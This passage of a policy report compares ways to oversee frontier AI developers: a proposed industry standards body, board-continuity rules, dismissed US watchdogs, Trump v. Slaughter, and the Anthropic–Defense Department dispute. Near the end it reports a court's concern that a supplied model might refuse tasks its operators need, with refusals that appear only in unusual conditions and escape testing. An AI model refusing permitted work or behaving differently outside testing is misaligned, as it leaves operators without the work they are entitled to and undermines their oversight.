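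Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the same pattern, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in it. An executive order reached the draft stage. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese article, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations may be right, since the two executives' objections could be why the draft lacked support. Both articles rely on the same report in The Information, which drew on unnamed sources.

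The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more, according to 李. In July the Office of Senator Warner (2026) had drafted an alternative, a bill that would establish an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board as part of a plan for testing advanced models before their public release.

### What FINRA's supervisor does

FINRA is a private organisation, but the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 places it under the oversight of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA generally has to file a proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and can reject it. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative, inspect its work and hear appeals against its penalties. If FINRA fails to enforce the rules, the SEC can remove its officers or suspend its registration.

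Suppose FINRA expels a brokerage firm for cheating its customers. The firm cannot carry on without FINRA, because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to be members. If the firm thinks its competitors pushed for the penalty, it can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

An AI standards body without such a supervisor would have much less authority. If it expelled a developer for hiding an incident, the developer could keep selling its model. A small developer that thought the big ones had written a rule to keep it out could only complain to the body itself or sue. If the body became too lenient, no agency could tighten its rules or replace its managers.

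Supervision leaves some problems unsolved. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members on its board, but Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' interests gradually change. They also point out that no FINRA examination has produced information that was itself a national security asset. An AI body's examinations would soon produce such information, and its access to unreleased models from every leading developer would make it a prime target for spies.

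### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

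Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), "frontier" being the industry's term for the most advanced models. 李 lists four planned functions:

- It would support outside testing of models before release.
- It would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would specify how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made voluntarily.
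- It would certify auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members thought the government's testing centre had too few resources and wanted to add to the tests it already runs. They had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, about becoming chief executive, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). They had also approached Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Other candidates under discussion included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and investor David Friedberg, though the group had not contacted everyone on its list.

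The group considered Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano for scientific adviser. Barnes founded and runs METR. Christiano advises the government's testing centre and, according to 李, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject well, but either appointment would need rules on conflicts of interest. Barnes, for example, would advise a body that certifies auditors while running an organisation that might need its certificate.

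The most disputed part of the plan is which companies it would cover. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would set the threshold, and some people in the industry fear it could use this power to make entry harder for competitors.

That fear is reasonable, because the founders have a commercial interest in where the threshold falls. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe thinks that many of the companies' views on safety are genuine. But he told Tom's Hardware, in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. The article cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. A costly test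 could both protect the public and hold back a cheaper competitor.

Meta opposes the whole approach. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to be responsible for its own products. Huang likewise calls AI safety an engineering problem for companies to solve. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, objects for nearly the opposite reason, because he wants companies to face lawsuits and prosecution when their agents hack. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reported that he rejected any antitrust exemption that would let companies collaborate, and any role for them in writing the rules. Without an exemption, competitors who agree on common rules may be accused of restraining trade.

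As far as is publicly known, SAFA had not launched by early December 2026. The companies had not announced its leaders or explained how it would enforce its standards.

### Who set the standards meanwhile?

| Task | Who did it in late 2026 | On whose terms |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Developers, government institutes and invited evaluators | The developers' own rules, or agreements that a developer can decline |
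| Deciding which risks should stop a release | Each developer | The developer's own framework |
| Setting rules for incident reports | California for the gravest incidents, and developers for most others | State law, or the developer's choice |
| Certifying auditors | Nobody, with California's criteria due by January 2028 | – |
| Making different evaluators' results comparable | Nobody | – |

The White House Accord added deadlines but no common standard. On 3 December its six signatories agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by then.

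The auditors will therefore start before anyone has certified them or agreed on what they should measure. Meta and Nvidia accepted these dates even though their chief executives had opposed a common regulator. The Accord lets each company hire its own auditor, which makes their acceptance less surprising.

Other governments have tried to fill part of the gap. In November, Canada and five other countries signed the Paris call for AI safety and security with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised to allow some independent testing and to give early warnings. But according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

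Canada also wants a "global technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 3 December that the board was urgently needed but did not confirm that it would go ahead (Global News (2026)). The board has no starting date.

### Rules that prevent a gap

The simplest way for legislators to prevent a gap is to let members stay past the end of their terms until their successors take office, as US law does for the National Transportation Safety Board. Such a rule could have kept Britain's data ethics board sitting in 2023, when the government let its members' terms run out.

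The rule that members may stay until they are replaced is weaker if it has a time limit. Members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from US federal employees, may stay for only one year after their terms end. In January 2017 the board lost its quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to decide cases, and in 2019 its last member had to leave. By the time it had a quorum again in March 2022, about 3,800 cases were waiting. The rule also doesn't protect members from dismissal, which is how the cyber board lost its members.

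A second safeguard is a duty to finish open inquiries. When Congress combined 22 agencies into DHS, the Homeland Security Act of 2002 provided that their pending proceedings would generally continue. A similar clause for the cyber board would have required DHS to reassign the Salt Typhoon inquiry when it dismissed the members. The 2002 Act did not protect the inquiry because the board was created later by executive order.

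The same Act transferred the agencies' assets to the new department and defined assets to include records and contracts. An AI reviewer's successor can use the records to see what its predecessor had already checked, and a contract may give it the right to continue checking.

METR and Anthropic, for example, could agree now that if METR closed, a qualified successor would inherit its access on the same terms after a security check. In a related proposal, Nguyen and colleagues want developers to commit money and access together for several years, so that developers cannot quietly withdraw either. The access would include models used only internally.

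Confidential records need more care, as the worries of Salt Typhoon's victims showed. Before companies hand anything over, they should know whether the reviewer's records may later go to another body. Any successor should have to keep the reviewer's promises of confidentiality.

Finally, a law can set a date for the successor to take over. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised savings banks. The act gave other regulators one year to take over the office's work and let the Treasury secretary postpone the handover by up to six months. The office continued to exist for 90 days after the handover, which meant its staff could answer questions from the people who had taken over.

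A deadline for setting up the new body works best when missing it has a consequence. If the old body has to stay open until the new one is ready, a government that wants to get rid of the old one has a reason to hurry. That reason disappears if the old body closes on a fixed day regardless, because the government can then get rid of it without setting up a replacement.

### A late body or a bad one?

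Waiting can produce a better design. Herr (2024), testifying to the Senate about the cyber board, recalled that the first American body for investigating air accidents dated from the 1920s, but that the present one emerged only in the 1970s, after long arguments over its membership, size and independence. He thought the cyber board should also change from its first form.

But aviation still had investigators during those arguments. The Civil Aeronautics Board investigated crashes from 1940 until 1967, when the National Transportation Safety Board took over. The new board was at first part of the Department of Transportation and became fully independent only in the mid-1970s, but it could learn from a body that was already working. The cyber board left its successors three published reports, but no inquiry in progress and no staff to train them.

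Hasty design also causes problems, one of which was that DHS could easily remove all the cyber board's members. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a badly designed AI body may need rebuilding after its first crisis of confidence, but they don't think the open questions justify delay. They would use company money for shared testing equipment but not for writing standards, and they would have public-interest institutions do the evaluations. Because the science of measurement is immature, they would certify a developer's procedures instead of a single version of a model, and describe early results as provisional.

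Delaying an investigation board seems more harmful than delaying a standards body. Logs disappear and witnesses forget, so nobody can fully make up for starting an inquiry two years late. An imperfect board may write a poor report, but others can dispute it and Congress can amend the law before the next incident. A bad standard is harder to undo because developers build their tests around it, auditors train in it, and the companies that helped write it have a reason to defend it. It may also reassure people who would otherwise have asked for a law. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation.

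Waiting for a perfect standard also has a downside, because developers keep releasing models in the meantime. Some of SAFA's planned work does not depend on a mature science of measurement. A common form for incident reports, for instance, needs only agreement on what happened, when, and whom the developer has told. A body could start with that and wait to certify models until evaluators have better tests.

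## How does overseeing a private firm differ from overseeing a government institution?

A standards body or an investigation board for AI would mainly oversee companies. Legislatures have much longer experience of overseeing their own governments, and anyone designing a body for AI will be tempted to copy their methods, some of which work only because the organisation under review belongs to the state. This section compares the organisations being overseen, since the overseer may be a government official in either case.

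| | A private AI developer | A government institution |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the overseer's authority | A law, or the company's consent | A constitution, a law, or an order from higher up |
| Access | What a law or contract provides | Often a general right to records, with exceptions for the most secret |
| Usual grounds for secrecy | Trade secrets and customers' privacy | Classification and open investigations |
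| Remedies | Fines, orders, lawsuits, loss of customers | New laws, budget cuts, court orders, dismissal of officials |
| Who funds the overseer | The company, donors, taxpayers or the industry | Taxpayers, usually through a budget that the government proposes |
| Who can remove the overseer | The company, if it invited the overseer, or the government | Often the head of the government under review |
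| What the public can demand | Little, except as customers, investors or litigants | Documents, court review and a vote |

Fining a company takes money from its owners, but fining a ministry mostly moves public money between accounts. Legislators who want to change an agency's behaviour therefore cut its budget, narrow its powers or force out its leaders.

Freedom of information laws generally cover government institutions but not private firms. The Protect Democracy Project could sue the US government under these laws over its AI testing framework, but it could not have sued OpenAI under them for the company's own testing rules. If OpenAI sends those rules to an agency, federal law generally lets the agency withhold them as confidential business information.

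### Inspectors general and committees of Congress

An inspector general works inside a US government agency, audits and investigates it, and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. Congress set up the system in 1978. Suppose the Defense Department's inspector general hears that an office has skipped required tests of an AI tool. She has a legal right to the office's records and can subpoena documents from the company that supplied the tool. The defense secretary may add comments to her regular reports but may not rewrite them before they go to Congress. He can stop an investigation that involves certain military and intelligence secrets, but he must tell Congress why.

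An embedded evaluator has a similar position inside a developer, but only while its contract lasts. Neither can order the organisation to change anything.

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Defense Department. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. Eight of the inspectors general sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful. She declined to reinstate anyone because the president could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

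Their offices stayed open under acting heads. An acting inspector general who hopes for the permanent job has a reason to please the president.

Congressional committees have stronger tools. They can call witnesses, subpoena documents and refuse an agency money. But if an official defies a subpoena, Congress normally relies on the Justice Department to prosecute, which the president controls. Members of the president's party may also prefer not to use these powers. A committee can summon the head of an AI company too, but it can withhold money only if the company sells to the government. Few legislators have the time or training to study a surveillance system in detail, which is one reason to have specialist boards.

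### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examines whether US counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. Congress created it in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and made it an independent agency in 2007. According to The Record, it has five seats for members from both parties, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for six-year terms.

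The board's statute entitles it to an agency's relevant records, including classified ones, and to interviews with its staff. If an agency refuses unreasonably, the board complains to the agency's head, who must ensure that it gets access. This access does not extend to covert operations. The board has much weaker access to private companies. It cannot order a telephone company to hand over documents. It has to ask the attorney general to issue a subpoena, and he may decline if he explains why.

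In 2014 the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported on the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. A court brief published by the Brennan Center calls the board indispensable to Congress's oversight of surveillance. The brief supports the board's dismissed members, but the phone records report illustrates its point, since few legislators could have gathered that evidence themselves.

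Bloomberg Law's *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board* (2025) reports that on 27 January 2025 Trump dismissed the board's three Democrats: chair Sharon Bradford Franklin, Ed Felten and Travis LeBlanc. Another seat was already empty, so only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained. LeBlanc told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board needs at least three members to conduct business. With fewer, it could not open or close projects, although the staff could continue work the members had already approved.

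The board also lost its quorum in early 2017 and did not regain one until October 2018. The members had some warning that time and finished several classified reports beforehand, including a detailed one on the CIA, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

LeBlanc and Felten sued and won at first. The statute does not expressly limit the president's power to remove members, but in May 2025 a district judge held that the board's structure and purpose showed Congress had intended a limit. The Justice Department appealed, arguing that the law contained no clear protection against removal and that Congress was unlikely to have created one when it rewrote the statute in 2007 (MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025)).

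On 1 July the appeals court suspended the judge's decision while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the court thought the government would probably win because the president can generally dismiss senior officers at will unless a statute clearly says otherwise. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) also adopted the Supreme Court's view that keeping a dismissed officer in power harms the government more than a wrongful dismissal harms the officer, a comparison that leaves out the people whose communications the agencies collect.

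Williams was still the only member in April 2026, when the board published a report supporting Section 702, a surveillance law that was about to expire. The law lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, which also picks up some Americans' messages. Senator Ron Wyden called Williams "a former Trump appointee" and said no one should fall for the report, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A spokesperson answered that the board was producing staff reports under rules the full board adopted in October 2024 for periods without a quorum.

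The rules make the report legitimate, but it is less useful than the board's 2023 report on the same law. In 2023 the three Democrats wanted a court to approve most searches for Americans' messages, and Williams and another Republican disagreed in writing. Members of Congress could compare both arguments then, but in 2026 nobody was left on the board to write the opposing argument.

European governments also have an interest in the board. The European Union lets companies send personal data to the United States partly because American officials promised independent checks on surveillance, and LeBlanc told Just Security that Europeans were asking whether those checks still met the standard. The board has kept its role in the arrangement, and Williams has met the EU's justice commissioner about it, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. If the EU lost confidence and ended the arrangement,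 much of the immediate cost would fall on companies that transfer data rather than on the agencies the board is supposed to watch.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress could try to protect members of such boards with a law that lets the president dismiss them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court made such protection much harder to secure. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, and she had sued. The court ruled against her six to three and overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners.

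The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Supreme Court's reasoning. The court held that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one president, so anyone who uses part of it must answer to the president, who must be free to dismiss them. It counted the FTC's powers to make binding rules, judge cases and sue companies as executive power. The three dissenting justices replied that the Constitution has no clause on dismissal and that independent agencies date from 1887. They predicted chaos as courts worked out which other officials the ruling covers.

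The same day, the court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, upholding its governors' protection from being fired because of the bank's distinct history. The administration had not let a governor answer the accusations against her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

According to the ruling, "When an agency 'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties, it exercises executive power." A regulator that could order an AI developer to withdraw a model would closely fit that description. Even if Congress gave its members fixed terms and reserved seats for both parties, the president could probably still dismiss every member who had fined a favoured company.

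A board that only examines government agencies and writes reports can more plausibly argue that it exercises no such power. The court did not decide that question, and the privacy board's statute also does not mention protection from dismissal. An American oversight body's legal independence from the president may therefore now be easier to defend if the body oversees the government than if it gives orders to companies. The investigation board in Senator Markey's bill would fall between these two, since it could subpoena private companies but not decide who was at fault.

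Congress may still create independent bodies to help with its own functions, according to a passage of the ruling quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. One such body is the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term. The president cannot dismiss him. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. A similar office for AI could examine how agencies use AI and publish its findings, but someone else would have to issue any order to a developer.

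The Congressional Research Service also lists quorum rules among the options left to Congress. Under such a rule, the Senate can restrain an agency by refusing to confirm the president's nominees, which may be a useful check on a regulator. But a president who wants less scrutiny can use the same rule to disable a watchdog by dismissing members until its board falls below quorum, as happened to the privacy board.

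The ruling binds only the federal government. It does not let the president dismiss California's attorney general, who can enforce the agreement on OpenAI's safety committee, or the officials who enforce the EU's AI Act.

### Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner

Britain gives more of this work to judges. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who must hold or have held high judicial office, oversees how the intelligence services and police use surveillance. If a minister signs a warrant to intercept a suspect's calls, the Commissioner or another judicial commissioner must normally approve it before the interception begins, though in urgent cases approval may follow within three working days. The American privacy board usually reports on a programme that is already running and cannot stop it.

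The prime minister appoints the Commissioner for three years on the recommendation of senior judges and the justice minister. The prime minister can dismiss the Commissioner on a few grounds, such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence, but otherwise needs the agreement of both Houses of Parliament. A government with a large majority might win the vote in the Commons, but it would first have to defend the dismissal in public, which Trump did not have to do.

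The design also has weaknesses. The term is short and renewable, so a Commissioner who wants to be reappointed depends on the prime minister, and ministers provide the staff and money. The prime minister also publishes the Commissioner's annual report and, after consulting the Commissioner, can leave out passages that would damage national security. The head of the government under review therefore has a redaction right much like a developer's.

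The Commissioner can demand information from both public officials and the telecommunications companies that carry out the interception. A single overseer can therefore compare a minister's warrant with what the company did.

### What does not carry over to companies

Unlike a government agency facing its own inspector general, a private company has constitutional rights against the government. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho, could refuse to admit a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The court recognised exceptions for closely regulated trades such as firearms. AI development is not such a trade today, so a law that let inspectors enter developers' offices without notice would invite a legal challenge.

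A private developer can avoid an overseer by leaving its jurisdiction, which a government agency cannot do. The developer might train its next model in a country with no inspectors, or hold back a product from a market with strict rules. Legislators can limit this by tying duties to sales. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to models sold in Europe wherever the developer trained them. An agency can, however, pass sensitive work to a contractor, whose records are harder for the public to get.

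Directors of an ordinary company owe duties to its shareholders. If a reviewer recommends a delay that would cost $200 million, the directors have to take the loss seriously, and investors may sue or replace them. The head of a government agency has no shareholders but faces pressure from ministers, who may want a programme to look successful before an election.

In other ways, companies face more outside pressure than government agencies do. Customers can leave a developer they no longer trust, an option people don't have with a surveillance agency. People harmed by a product can usually sue its maker, but those who suspect government surveillance may be unable to get a court to hear their claims. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not show that the government was certain to intercept their messages.

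The threat of losing customers depends on whether they learn of a fault and have another provider to switch to. The threat is strongest when one customer is very large, and the largest customers include governments.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A government that buys a developer's models and also oversees the developer has power over it as both a customer and an overseer. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how their relationship broke down.

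In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet be trusted to carry out lethal operations by itself, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do with information about Americans. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

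The department objected to a supplier having any say over military decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later said Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to phone them for permission if it needed an exception during an operation. Officers could hardly rely on such a system in an emergency. It also seems reasonable that elected leaders, rather than a company, should decide what the armed forces may lawfully do.

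On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage national security systems, and told defence contractors to end all business with it. His department then designated the company under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

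In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and had not let it respond first. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract. Agencies later discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model, which was hard to reconcile with fear of sabotage. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

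The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation, citing the "active military conflict" of the time, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had noble intentions, but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the company would design a model to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

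The department may therefore exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

In May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the department could decline to buy the model if it did not suit, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reported. The objection has some force, since most developers train their models to refuse certain requests.

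On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the full court had not decided whether to take the case, but Morse predicted that it probably would (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The two courts' views of the technical risk conflict less than their judgments do. Lin found it undisputed that once the department has a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down. The appeals court was worried about what Anthropic might build into a model before delivering it. The department and its cloud providers test every new model first, but these tests can miss a refusal that appears only in unusual conditions. That limitation applies to any developer's model, however, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's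 technology was no riskier than other developers'.

### Who could see misuse, and who could see a faulty model?

Suppose an office in the Defense Department gives an AI model location data on Americans and asks it to list everyone who attended certain protests. The model's list includes some people who were nowhere near the protests. The office may have misused the model by making the request, and the wrong names may be a failure by the company that supplied it.

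If the model were Claude, Anthropic would probably not learn of either. The version for national security users, Claude Gov, gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the requests. Anthropic's two restrictions were contractual promises that it had no technical means to enforce. METR's evaluators at Anthropic would know no more, because the company does not have this data.

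The department's inspector general could read the requests and question the staff who wrote them. A committee of Congress could do the same if it knew to ask. The privacy board could investigate if the requests were part of a counterterrorism programme, but with one member it probably could not open a new project. All of these overseers are part of the government, and the president can dismiss the inspector general and, for now, the board's members.

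Investigating the wrong names requires different knowledge. The inspector general could establish that the list was wrong but would struggle to tell whether the data, the instructions or the model caused the errors. METR or Anthropic's own researchers could look for a cause in the model's training, but they would need examples of the failure, which the department may have classified. The department's testers can try the model on realistic tasks, but they did not train it and may have approved it themselves.

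The inspector general seems best placed to combine evidence from the department and its supplier, because she can read the department's documents and subpoena the supplier's. She would still need experts who understand how developers train models. A contract could let her call in an outside evaluator with a security clearance, and require the department to keep the requests and the supplier to keep its test results. Britain's Commissioner can already question both an agency and the telecommunications company that helped it, but the law does not clearly extend this power to a company that supplies an AI model.

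A supplier can also try to find out for itself how a customer uses its model. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive once questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a software company that worked with the department. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it. Michael's memo nevertheless listed the question among the reasons for treating Anthropic as a risk. This gives other suppliers who want to keep the department's business a reason not to ask how their models are used.
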